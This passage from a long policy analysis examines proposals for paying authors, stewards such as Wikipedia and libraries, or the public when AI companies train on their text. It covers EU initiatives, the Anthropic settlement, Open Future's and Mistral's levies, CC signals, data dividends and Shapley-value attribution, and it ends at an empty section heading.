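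Fifteen states, including Germany, backed Germany's later initiative by 20 November, when culture ministers met in Brussels. Reports differ mainly because the number rose. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported Germany and ten others on 17 November. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, and Cornelißen both report that Germany had 14 partners at the meeting, among them France, Poland and Spain. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reported that thirteen countries in total were calling for a revision of EU copyright rules at Germany's initiative. That could be a separate appeal or a different count of the same one.

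The 15 states urged the Commission to propose a law soon. They want authors and other rightholders to receive appropriate payment when AI companies use their works, while those companies keep lawful access to protected material. As Hesse describes it, the initiative doesn't specify how rightholders should be paid, so the 15 signatures shouldn't count as support for the charge on output that Germany's justice minister had already proposed on 9 November.

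The Commission took replies to its consultation until 3 November, according to forschungsdaten.info's *Europäische Kommission*. It expects to present an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in the first quarter of 2027, and a legislative package touching on copyright is in its work programme for the second quarter. On 1 December members of the European Parliament voted, evidently in committee, by 21 votes with three abstentions to recommend that the strategy put human creativity first (Schlinger (2026), in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on any law. They took about two and a half years to agree on the 2019 directive, so AI companies are unlikely to owe anything under new EU rules before 2029 or so.

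### Do the fees reach authors?

A payment to rightholders isn't necessarily a payment to authors. In the largest payment so far, Anthropic's settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' share depends heavily on the rules for dividing the money.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. To qualify, a book had to be on the list of works Anthropic had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent identifier. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates, but others were excluded because their owners had never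 registered them, including many foreign books. US law allows statutory damages only for works registered in time, so authors who had not registered their books had little bargaining power.

For trade and university-press books, the author and publisher each get half by default. The $3,000 per book reflects the risk of a trial at which a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work. It is not a market price for training on a book, because Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated copies and got no licence for future training.

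In direct licensing deals, what the author gets depends on the publishing contract. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of $10 million. Academics complained that nobody had asked them, but many had signed over their rights years before. Later that year HarperCollins needed authors' consent to license some of its non-fiction titles for AI training, and offered them $2,500 a book, half of the $5,000 fee for a three-year licence.

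The law can guarantee authors a share of the revenue, and where it does, collective schemes serve them better than private deals. For decades the German collecting society VG Wort paid publishers a fixed part of the money it collected, until the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that publishers weren't entitled to it merely as publishers. Legislators let publishers share again in 2021, but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds by default. The EU's press publishers' right similarly requires that journalists get an "appropriate share" of the revenue, but doesn't set a figure.

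Even a split that favours authors would give each of them a modest sum. Suppose AI companies paid €300 million a year for text in one country. After a 10 percent deduction for administration, €270 million would remain, and authors' two-thirds would come to €180 million. Divided equally among 400,000 authors, that is €450 each. But collecting societies don't divide money equally, and an output charge gives them no record of whose works a model used. They would probably divide the money by sales or by their existing distribution keys. The bestselling authors would then receive the most, although there is no obvious reason a model would benefit from works in proportion to their sales.

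The authors' case for these schemes is strongest where it relies on a statute that guarantees authors a share, and weakest where it relies on licensing deals between publishers and AI companies. Advocates, especially publishers, tend to cite these deals as evidence that authors can be paid.

### Works and contributors outside the schemes

Copyright schemes pay people who own copyright, so they pay nothing for a novel from 1890 or to the library that scanned it. A few countries have tried to address this with a "paying public domain", in which commercial users of out-of-copyright works pay a fee. Argentina's fee goes to its national arts fund, which supports living artists, not the people who digitise old books. A similar charge on AI companies could raise money, but it would put a price on works that copyright law deliberately makes free after a fixed term, which many supporters of the commons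 would see as a loss.

Openly licensed text is more complicated, because it does have rightholders. Anyone who publishes under CC BY-SA 4.0, Wikipedia's current licence, waives any right to collect royalties from users of the work, including through a collecting society, except where the law does not allow that right to be waived. If a new statutory right to payment could be waived, Wikipedia's editors have probably waived it already. If it could not, millions of them would acquire a claim, whether they wanted one or not.

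The German plan suits open contributors well in principle, since it rewards people who leave their works available for training without charge, as Wikipedia's editors already do. But paying them would be difficult. A collecting society would need each editor's legal name and bank account, and some pseudonymous editors would refuse to give them for their own safety. If the pool assigned €30 a year to an article with 300 contributors, each would be due 10 cents, which is less than the payment would cost to process.

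Programmers would have a further problem, because open-source maintainers have no established collecting society comparable to GEMA. It is also unclear whether generated code would count as competing content under the German plan. Yet AI developers seem to value public code highly, judging by the Olmo mix.

Stewards fall outside the schemes because they own few of the rights in what they host. A right held by authors gives stewards no claim to the money, even if the authors want them to have it. A law could let contributors assign their shares to a steward, but each contributor would first have to register, and most wouldn't do so for a few cents.

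Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, doesn't want contributors to have a claim to payment. *Key Issues* (2026), its outline for the Commission's consultation, calls for a general fund for the open information ecosystem, financed by a levy, with "no remuneration right". This is probably because a right to payment for each use would put a price on material its owners chose to give away. A fund could pay for servers, scanning and software maintenance without anyone having to work out who wrote which sentence.

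## The case for a levy that funds shared institutions

Supporters of a levy start from the works and people that copyright schemes leave out. Paul Keller, policy director of the European digital-commons think tank Open Future, makes this argument in a 2026 essay for the online magazine Bot Populi. Besides public-domain and openly licensed works, he lists publicly funded research, government data and decades of everyday posts among the omissions, hardly any of which has an owner who could sign a licence.

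Nobody can work out what each text contributed either, and opponents of compulsory payment agree. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that there is no feasible way to identify rightholders and pay them in proportion to what their works added. ITIF concludes that compulsory payment is unworkable, while Keller concludes that payment has to be collective and should go to the institutions that keep information open.

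Keller's conclusion needs a second premise, that libraries, archives and projects like Wikipedia do continuing work that AI developers rely on and that costs money every year. Without it, the difficulty of paying individuals is no reason to pay a library instead. The two premises imply different amounts, because a levy meant to return value should grow with AI revenue, while one meant to cover upkeep should follow the cost of servers and staff. Most proposals combine them, setting the charge as a share of revenue and choosing recipients by their role in upkeep.

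Supporters also argue that only a compulsory charge can reach the companies with the money. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses only licensed material, and the news publishers who supplied their archives will share 50 percent of its licence revenue instead of taking a fee up front. In Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a supporter of a levy doubts that the model can compete and expects the publishers' half to be worth almost nothing. If the model earned €2 million, the publishers would receive €1 million, whereas a 1 percent levy on a €5 billion market would raise €50 million. In exchange for that larger pool, rightholders would give up the power to refuse any particular developer.

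### From a voluntary consortium to a compulsory charge

In 2023 Huang and Siddarth made three proposals and hoped that AI companies would mostly contribute voluntarily. First, companies would pay membership fees to a consortium that monitors the effects of AI, audits models, sets standards and builds shared tools, such as filters for machine-written text. Second, companies would have to add good data to the commons, including the datasets they train on and records of how people use their products. Third, people who supplied feedback or specialist data to improve a model would get a stake in it or a say in how it is run.

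Huang and Siddarth treated taxation as a fallback for funding the consortium, in case the membership fees didn't materialise. They were wary of taxes because they saw no obvious answer to some basic questions, such as whether the company that trains a model or the company that sells a product built on it should pay. None of their three proposals would pay the running costs of an existing steward. The data contributions would help researchers and smaller developers more than they would help Wikipedia.

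In June 2023, Keller proposed a compulsory levy in Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright*. Anyone commercially deploying a generative model trained on large amounts of public content would pay it, and the money would support the digital commons or another public good, such as a global climate adaptation fund. He doubted that national laws could impose the levy and looked to a United Nations agreement instead. At this stage, his proposal kept authors' right to opt out of training, and the levy covered works that had not been opted out.

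Two years later, Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025) turned the idea into a policy for Europe. The recipients were now creators and rightholders, public service media, libraries and museums, open content platforms, and "public AI", meaning models that governments fund and run in the public interest. His *Bot Populi* essay added that a levy paying only through copyright bodies, as India's plan would, only moves money within the commercial information economy. He also conceded that copyright licensing may work better for music and film.

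### The 2026 mechanism

The most developed proposal for such a levy is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper published on 10 November 2026 as a contribution to the European Commission's copyright consultation.

The levy is due when a company commercially supplies access in the EU to an AI model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company is based and wherever the training took place. Nearly every large model was trained on such content, so nobody has to prove that a particular book or web page was used. Keller had already argued in Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) that a levy removes the need for the itemised reports that individual licences require.

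The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. Suppose a travel agency sells €50 million of holidays a year and pays €1 million for a model that answers customers' questions. Read literally, the rule makes the model's supplier pay a percentage of the €1 million, but not of the holiday sales. The 2025 paper proposed a broader levy on revenue from any AI system or service built on such models. The narrower levy avoids charging the same value twice, but the amount owed depends heavily on how "model access" is defined.

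In exchange, rightholders lose the opt-out that EU law now gives them for commercial data mining. Anyone who wants to keep a work out of training has to put it behind a paywall or another access control, where ordinary licensing still applies. The scheme doesn't cover retrieval, so a newspaper could still charge a chatbot's operator for fetching today's articles.

This exchange is probably the most contentious part. A large publisher already has a paywall, but a blogger who now relies on robots.txt would have to either leave the site open to everyone, including AI developers, or close it to ordinary readers. Some would close their sites, which is the enclosure that supporters of the commons want to prevent. Creative Commons instead supports opt-outs and asked the Commission for a common standard and a European registry to make them work. The Berne Convention objection to compulsory licences,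 set out in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, also applies here.

Creators would get a statutory claim to payment that they could not sign away, and collecting societies would have to administer it. The ban on waivers would stop publishers from taking authors' claims through standard contracts. But the ban would also give Wikipedia's editors a claim, which the fund Creative Commons wants would not.

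The obligation does not cover research, or developing and releasing a model under an open-source licence. If another company then sells access to the model, that company must pay. This is a sensible way to treat developers who give their models away, because the charge falls on whoever earns the money.

The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest, a fixed share, goes to stewards, which Open Future lists as cultural heritage institutions, open knowledge projects and public service media. No share goes to public AI, which the 2025 paper included. It's unclear whether a foundation that maintains open-source software would count as an open knowledge project.

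Most of the money would therefore go through the copyright bodies that Keller had criticised as too narrow a channel. The reason is probably political, since few musicians and novelists would support a levy that ended their opt-out and gave them a minority of the proceeds. This weakens the claim that the levy is a fund for the commons, because it is closer to a copyright payment scheme with a portion reserved for stewards.

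Open Future doesn't set a rate or the size of the shares. It also doesn't specify which open models the levy would cover or what "unit of use" would apply to "deemed model access". It consulted Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal. Both companies sell in Europe and would benefit from the end of opt-outs, so their participation shows that some developers will discuss a levy on these terms, but it is weak evidence of how the American companies that would pay most of the levy would respond.

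### Mistral's version

Mistral had made its own proposal eight months earlier, when its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called in the *Financial Times* on 20 March 2026 for a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. The proceeds would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes him as saying that, in return, providers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online.

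Reports of the rate differ because Mensch didn't give one, according to ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies*. Tech.eu repeats a figure of 1 to 5 percent from another report but notes that Mistral hadn't confirmed it. Electron Libre's *Mistral proposes a fund for culture* gives 3 to 5 percent. The best-sourced figure is 1 to 1.5 percent, which Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of external affairs, gave to AFP, whose report appeared in Columbia Gorge News.

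Mistral's fund would invest in new work, so an author whose books trained the model would get nothing unless the fund later backed one of their projects. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* identifies this as the main gap for creators, most of whom regard individual payment as crucial. Stewards of existing work might also get nothing. A library that keeps a million scanned books online produces no new content, and it is unclear whether a fund for the cultural sectors would pay for its servers. Sacem, the French music collecting society, cautiously welcomed the idea, but producers preferred voluntary licences, according to Electron Libre.

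Mistral would benefit from the legal protection. A month before Mensch's article, the French news site Mediapart accused the company of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs but can't completely exclude popular works because they are copied so widely online. But Mistral would also pay the levy. Because it sells mainly in Europe, a charge on EU revenue would probably take a bigger share of its total income than of OpenAI's or Google's.

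The European Parliament had rejected a similar bargain ten days before the article appeared. ITPro reports that its March resolution ruled out a global licence letting developers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Both Mistral's plan and Open Future's depend on Parliament changing that position.

### What the money would amount to

Suppose companies earn €5 billion a year from supplying model access in the EU, and the levy is 1.5 percent, the top of the range that Herblin-Stoop gave. The fund would receive €75 million a year. If stewards got 30 percent, they would receive €22.5 million and creators €52.5 million. The revenue figure and the 30 percent share are illustrative.

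The Wikimedia Foundation spent about $178 million in the year to June 2024, or very roughly €160 million. The whole steward share, €22.5 million, would cover about a seventh of that, and the Foundation would have to compete for it with thousands of libraries, archives and museums, and with public broadcasters whose budgets are far larger. German households pay about €9 billion a year for public broadcasting, so the whole share is less than one day of that income. If the fund divided its money by budget, broadcasters would take nearly all of it, though it would add little to their budgets. The rule for dividing money among stewards could therefore matter more to Wikipedia than the rate of the levy.

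The same sum is large for a small organisation. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons announced a goal of raising $5 million for its next set of tools. The steward share would be about five times that amount.

The stewards' share also changes a lot with the rate and the split:

| Levy rate on €5 billion | Total fund | Stewards at 10% | Stewards at 30% | Stewards at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
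| 1% | €50 million | €5 million | €15 million | €25 million |
| 1.5% | €75 million | €7.5 million | €22.5 million | €37.5 million |
| 3% | €150 million | €15 million | €45 million | €75 million |
| 5% | €250 million | €25 million | €75 million | €125 million |

A levy's base can matter more than its rate. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on copyright and AI, proposed in his July 2025 draft an interim fee of 5 to 7 percent of AI companies' global revenue. If the EU accounts for a quarter of their sales, global revenue in this example is €20 billion and the fee would raise between €1 billion and €1.4 billion, at least 13 times as much as the levy above. Keller noted at the time that the draft didn't specify whose revenue would count or from which activities.

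The example also supports paying institutions. Dividing €52.5 million among 1.5 million writers, musicians and artists would give each €35 a year before administrative costs, which wouldn't change anyone's decision to write a book. The €22.5 million for stewards could employ 250 engineers and archivists at €90,000 each, and they could keep a lot of material online. Money for stewards would probably do more per euro to sustain the supply of open information. That comparison is irrelevant if the purpose is to compensate people whose work was used, as many authors would point out.

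### Reciprocity without a law

Creative Commons has also tried to get something back from AI developers without waiting for legislation. In June 2025 it launched the CC signals project, promising a framework of "preference signals" to increase reciprocity, according to its announcement as reproduced in The Living Library's *Introducing CC Signals*. People who published a collection would attach a statement of what they wanted in return for AI use, such as credit, and developers would follow it because it was the accepted norm.

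Less than a year later, the organisation had stopped relying on norms alone. Contributors and stewards had consistently told it that a preference nobody can enforce doesn't shift power, according to *Update on CC Signals* (2026). Evidence from robots.txt, an older voluntary signal, supports them. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a TollBit report that 30 percent of web scrapes ignore explicit robots.txt instructions. TollBit sells tools for charging bots, so it has an interest in the figure. But even if the true rate is half that, a developer who obeys the signal gives up data that less scrupulous rivals still collect.

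CC signals is now a standard contract. A library or publisher that offers bulk access to its collection, for example through a dataset download, would first ask the developer to accept set terms. The May plan exempted public interest uses from the conditions. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, the Munch Museum and others worked on the first contract in Chicago on 2 and 3 November, and Creative Commons expects to release an early test version in the first months of 2027. *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) reports that several organisations are exploring early adoption, so there is no evidence yet on whether developers will sign.

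The contract binds only developers who want the bulk download. Others can crawl the same text from the public pages without signing anything. Bargaining power therefore comes from convenience, much as with the access that Wikimedia already sells to AI companies. This should work for large, frequently updated or awkwardly formatted collections, but poorly for a small site that a crawler can copy in an afternoon.

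Some people in the open movement dislike the idea altogether. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) complained that conditional access has nothing to do with open access and amounts to locking content down. He would rather Creative Commons helped build free language models for everyone. He has a point about the direction Creative Commons is taking, since it made its name by removing conditions and is now writing new ones. But stewards under pressure from crawlers are already restricting access, often with tools that also block researchers and archivists, so the realistic alternative to conditional access may be worse.

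The contract could work alongside a levy. In its consultation outline Creative Commons asked for conditional access and voluntary licensing alongside its levy-financed fund.

### Pass-through, capture and free products

Companies would probably pass a levy on to their customers. A study for the European Parliament (2025) found that the cost of royalties would fall more on end users than on AI firms. That makes sense because a charge on every competitor is easier to add to prices than a charge on a single firm. The price increase would be small at Mistral's rate. To keep the same income, a provider that charges €20 a month would need to raise its price to about €20.30 under a 1.5 percent levy and about €21.05 under a 5 percent levy.

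Pass-through weakens one popular argument for the levy, that it would take back profits AI companies made from other people's work. If users pay, the levy is more like a small tax on people who benefit from the commons, which is still a reasonable way to fund the commons. The same study found that a statutory licence, with a regulator setting the rate, left society better off than the alternatives under most of its assumptions. According to the study, licensing markets would suffer from high clearance costs and too many opt-outs.

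Small developers have a stronger objection. At a panel in Brussels in October 2025, Giuseppe Abbamonte of the European Commission's digital department warned that a tax like Keller's could bankrupt smaller "ethical" developers, according to CEPIC's *Open Future advocates a radical idea* (2025). A revenue charge applies even to a company that makes a loss. A company with €10 million in EU sales and €15 million in costs would pay €150,000 at 1.5 percent, increasing its loss by 3 percent, or €500,000 at 5 percent, increasing its loss by 10 percent. Abbamonte's worry seems exaggerated at the lower rate, and at the higher rate a revenue threshold would address most of it.

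Governments might also take the money without touching the fund, by cutting their own grants to the institutions it supports. If a national archive receives €2 million from the levy and its ministry then cuts its grant by €2 million, the AI companies have in effect paid the ministry. Libraries, archives and public broadcasters are especially exposed because governments already finance most of them. Wikipedia is less exposed because it depends mainly on donations. A rule that levy money must add to existing budgets would help, but it would be hard to enforce because nobody knows what the grant would otherwise have been.

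Open Future's legal design protects creators better than stewards. A statutory claim belongs to the creators, so a finance minister can't easily redirect it. Stewards have no such claim and receive a share only because the legislature grants it. A later parliament could reduce that share in a difficult budget year, or creators could challenge it as a deduction from their money. German publishers lost their automatic share of VG Wort's payments in court for a related reason.

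Capture can also happen between countries. Keller himself asked in Bot Populi how much of the revenue should go to multilateral cultural institutions instead of staying in the jurisdiction that collects it. People all over the world produced the material that Europeans read and AI developers train on. The Wikimedia Foundation is based in San Francisco, and many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors live outside Europe. Mistral's fund for Europe's cultural sectors would presumably exclude them. Open Future's categories of stewards could include them, but legislators spending European money will be tempted to add a residence requirement.

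The weakest point of the design is its treatment of free products. If companies owe money only on revenue from model access, a chatbot funded by advertising or a search engine that places AI-written answers above its results may owe nothing. Yet a free answer on a search page may keep more readers away from Wikipedia than a paid programming assistant does. The levy could therefore charge companies that sell subscriptions while exempting those that compete most directly with the commons for readers.

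"Deemed model access" is probably Open Future's attempt to close this gap. On that reading, the law would treat a free product as if the company had sold access to it, and the open question about the unit of use is how to measure that sale. If a search engine gave European users 2 billion free AI answers a month and the law valued each at €0.002, the deemed revenue would be €48 million a year, and a 1.5 percent levy would raise only €720,000. At €0.01 an answer, it would raise €3.6 million. The regulator's choice of notional price would largely determine how much the levy raises, and companies would lobby hard over it.

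A levy on advertising income would raise more, but someone would have to decide how much of a search page's earnings come from the AI answer at the top and how much from the links below it.

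## The case for paying individuals or the whole public

Open Future's levy would pay creators through collecting societies and reserve a fixed share for stewards. Someone who has answered programming questions on a public forum for ten years might get none of that money. Other proposals would pay people directly. Some economists and computer scientists regard supplying data as work and want companies to pay for it. Others argue that AI models draw on a culture that everyone inherited, so everyone should get a share, including people who have never posted anything online.

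People use "data dividend" to mean either a wage for contributors or an equal share for everyone. California Governor Gavin Newsom called for one in a 2019 speech, and Noema's *Data As Labor* reported that a legislative task force was still working out what it might mean. A wage depends on what each person contributed, which someone has to measure. An equal share needs no measurement, but it gives a Wikipedia editor with 50,000 edits the same amount as someone who has never made one.

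### Data as labour

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that technology companies treat data as free, which gives users little incentive to supply it and sends the gains to a few firms. They mostly had consumer platforms in mind. In a summary of the paper with the same title, Lanier and Weyl give examples such as tagging a friend in a photo and reviewing a barbershop.

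Their economic argument is about monopsony, a market in which one or a few buyers have most of the power and buy less to keep prices low. On this view, people supply less and worse data than they would if companies competed for it, which also makes AI products worse. The remedies include "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify the quality of members' data, and possibly a minimum data wage.

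Providing data resembles labour more in bargaining power than in effort. Asking a smart speaker to skip a song takes hardly any effort, but the person asking has about as little influence over the terms as a worker in a town with one employer. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, do work in the ordinary sense, but they have no employer and have already given the text to everyone. A platform could pay users through their accounts, whereas a developer training on Common Crawl usually doesn't know who wrote a page.

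AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training examples, which supports the claim that payment brings in better data. But these payments are for new data, and the people whose existing text trained the models get nothing from them.

### Bargaining as a group

One person withdrawing their data has almost no effect on a large model. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to diminishing returns, with each extra piece of data improving a model less than the one before.

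Suppose a model's error rate falls by about 7 percent each time its training data doubles. If one contributor in a million leaves, the error rate rises by 0.00001 percent. Losing 1 percent of the data raises it by 0.1 percent, and losing half raises it by about 7 percent. A data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data, therefore has to be very large or very well targeted to have much effect. A few thousand people who answer questions about one obscure programming language could probably do more damage by stopping than a million people who post on general topics.

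Diminishing returns work in people's favor when they give data to a smaller competitor. On the same curve, a startup with a thousandth as much data as the market leader would see its error rate fall by 21 percent if people who produced 1 percent of the leader's data gave the startup copies. Vincent and colleagues call this "conscious data contribution" and think it suits small groups better than a strike does. They also discuss deliberately giving companies bad data, which may be illegal and, on an open site, would spoil the text for readers too.

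These tactics are hard to use in the commons. Wikipedia's editors can't withhold articles from AI developers without withholding them from everybody, and any article they publish is available to the market leader as well as to startups. Older copies also stay in circulation, so a strike would affect only new material.

Vincent acknowledges this tension in a later blog post. A market in data depends on excluding people who don't pay, while open projects aim to give everyone access. Data that one group shares openly can also weaken another group's bargaining position. A publisher of medical reference books, for example, will struggle to charge an AI developer much for training data if the developer can use free research papers instead. Vincent's suggestions include public funding for the commons, more deals like the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, and an easy way for communities to keep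 publishing openly.

He also thinks AI companies might gain from stricter rules, because they too sell text that competitors copy. In his example, a company risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a rival that trained a cheaper model on the company's outputs. If the same rules stopped the rival, paying $3 billion for data would leave the company $2 billion better off. But a company could lobby to protect its own outputs without agreeing to pay for anyone else's.

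A coalition could also run into competition law, which treats price agreements among sellers with suspicion. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may stop people from organising at all, and suggests that legal concerns may be the most basic obstacle.

### Measuring what each source adds

Paying people for their contributions requires measuring those contributions. One method is to train a model on everything, train it again without one source, and pay that source's contributors based on the difference in performance. This badly undervalues sources that overlap.

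In a simple example with three sources, A and B are near-duplicates, such as two sites carrying almost the same encyclopedia, and C is different. On some measure of quality, a model trained on A or B alone scores 60, and one trained on C alone scores 30. Training on both A and B still gives 60, because the second copy adds nothing. Adding C to A, B, or both raises the score to 100.

Removing only A or only B from the full set doesn't lower the model's value, because each can replace the other. Removing C lowers it by 40. Payment on this basis gives C 40 and the other two nothing, although a model with neither A nor B would be worth only 30.

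The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It is a contributor's average added value over every order in which the contributors could join. For contributor i in a set N of n contributors, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S is worth. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the value that i adds by joining S.

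With three sources there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 31.67 | 31.67 | 36.67 |

The averages add up to 100 (apart from rounding), so they divide the full value. Coalitions matter because, in the same example, a developer loses nothing if A leaves alone but loses 70 if A and B leave together.

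The Shapley value has its own problem with copies. If B didn't exist, A would get 65 and C would get 35. Once another site copies A's text, A's share falls to 31.67 and the copying site gets the same amount. If 100 sites carried the text, each would get about 0.6, including the one whose volunteers wrote it. Wikipedia's licence allows such copying and many sites do it, so a payment scheme would first have to identify the original.

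Someone also has to choose the test that defines v. A test of programming would favour public code, and a test of French history would favour encyclopedias and books. No test is neutral, and each group of contributors would lobby for the one that suited it.

Even with an agreed measure, how much money each person gets depends on the payment rule. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, estimated how much each record helped small models on ten tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and converted those estimates into payments using several rules. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. One rule gave nearly equal payments when each person had supplied a single record. Two others produced an index of around 80 in some cases, about twice the figure for US incomes,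 and on one task the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. The models were tiny by today's standards, but payments based on larger models would probably also be sensitive to the rule.

### What attribution can do at full scale

An exact Shapley calculation needs a trained model for every combination of sources. For the 30 sources in the Common Pile, that means more than a billion training runs. Researchers can sample some of the combinations or use small models instead, but then the payments depend on how accurate the approximation is.

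Influence functions take less computation because they estimate the effect of removing one record without retraining the model. Vincent and colleagues checked such estimates against models they had actually retrained. The average correlation was 0.93 for simple logistic regression but only 0.24 for a neural network, although it was 0.79 for the neural network's 50 most influential records. Estimates that are fairly good for the most influential records and poor for the rest are adequate for debugging a model, but paying every contributor requires a reasonable estimate for each one.

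Researchers have since scaled up both this approach and plain text search. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, searching trillions of tokens in seconds. A match doesn't show that the training text caused the answer. Google's TrackStar, presented the same year, estimates influence for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 160 billion tokens of training text, about a thirty-seventh of the Olmo mix. The passages it ranked as most influential were often not the ones that stated the relevant fact, so readers might credit different sources than the algorithm does.

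Current methods can show that a model has memorised a passage and can give rough scores to large sources, but they can't produce a defensible payment for each of the millions of contributors to a frontier model. Outsiders couldn't check the result anyway, because developers don't publish their training data.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that valuing contributions reliably would make them easier to compare but would not change the imbalance of power. If the AI industry can go without licences altogether, even a publisher that knows exactly what its archive is worth may not be able to get paid for it.

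### A share for everyone

An equal payment avoids the measurement problem. The most developed argument for one borrows from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine held that land originally belonged to everyone, so farmers deserved the crops they grew but owed everybody else a ground rent for the land. He proposed a 10 percent tax on inherited property to fund a single payment to everyone reaching 21 and an annual payment from the age of 50.

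Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, proposes a "data rent" on the same model. AI companies would pay a fixed charge per gigabyte of training data into a fund reserved for a basic income. Vipra doesn't try to price anyone's data, because isolating one person's contribution is practically impossible and data is worth most in combination.

Vipra argues that AI encloses people's capacity to earn a living by thinking, much as land was once enclosed. In this account, data is only a convenient thing to tax. The capacity to earn is closer to land than text is, because many people can use the same text at once, but an employer who gives a task to a model no longer pays a person to do it. The argument would give something to call-centre workers, whom copyright schemes leave out. But it makes the payment compensation for lost work, so Wikipedia editors have no stronger claim than anyone else,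 and it depends on AI displacing a great many workers.

The per-gigabyte charge is the weakest part. The Olmo mix is roughly 24,000 gigabytes, assuming four bytes per token. Paying each of the EU's 450 million residents €100 a year would take €45 billion. If that came from 20 training runs the size of Olmo's, the charge would have to be about €95,000 per gigabyte. A non-profit laboratory that gives its model away would owe €2.25 billion per run, the same as a company with a billion customers. A fixed licence fee creates the same competition problem, but less severely. The charge is also the same for a gigabyte of shop listings as for a gigabyte of encyclopedia articles.

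Other proposals would take the money from companies' profits or shares. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, nothing is due on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, and the rate then rises in steps from 1 percent to 50 percent. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion a year. A company with a profit of $220 billion would owe 1 percent of the excess, or $1 billion, which is 12 cents for each person in the world. A company might sign early because it would gain goodwill immediately, while huge profits are uncertain. That uncertainty also makes it hard to know whether the company would honour the promise once it became expensive.

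A public wealth fund would own assets on the public's behalf and pay out some of the returns. Vipra mentions the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US fund that would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' value each year in shares, and a tax on land. Shares let the public gain from a fast-growing company that has no profit yet. They also give the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate, and residents would lose out if AI shares fell.

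National funds leave out most of the world. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists cash transfers, equity in AI companies and a global development fund as ways to share the proceeds across borders. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to the same paper. Concentrating the money on them would do far more good than paying everybody equally, but it would abandon the idea that each person is owed a share.

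### How much each person would get

Equal payments would be tiny under current levy proposals. The table divides several possible levy yields by the EU's 450 million residents and by the world's population of about 8.2 billion.

| Annual yield | Per EU resident | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| €75 million (1.5% levy on €5 billion) | €0.17 | under €0.01 |
| €250 million (5% levy on €5 billion) | €0.56 | €0.03 |
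| €1.4 billion (7% of €20 billion in global revenue) | €3.11 | €0.17 |
| €5.9 billion (EU digital tax, Commission estimate) | €13.11 | €0.72 |
| €25 billion (EU digital tax, Parliament's version, highest estimate) | €55.56 | €3.05 |

In the first two rows, the cost of making the payments could use up much of the money. The payments in the other rows are also too small to change anyone's life, though €13 per person would be noticeable to a family of four.

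A payment of €1,000 a year to every EU resident would cost €450 billion. A 5 percent levy would raise that much only if companies earned €9 trillion from AI in the EU, about half of the bloc's annual output. Equal dividends therefore make sense mainly as preparation for a world in which AI does a large share of paid work. If that world is likely to arrive soon, there is good reason to set up a fund now, while the sums are small and fewer interests are at stake. Otherwise, the same money would do more good as grants to a few hundred institutions.

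### Taxing technology companies without attribution

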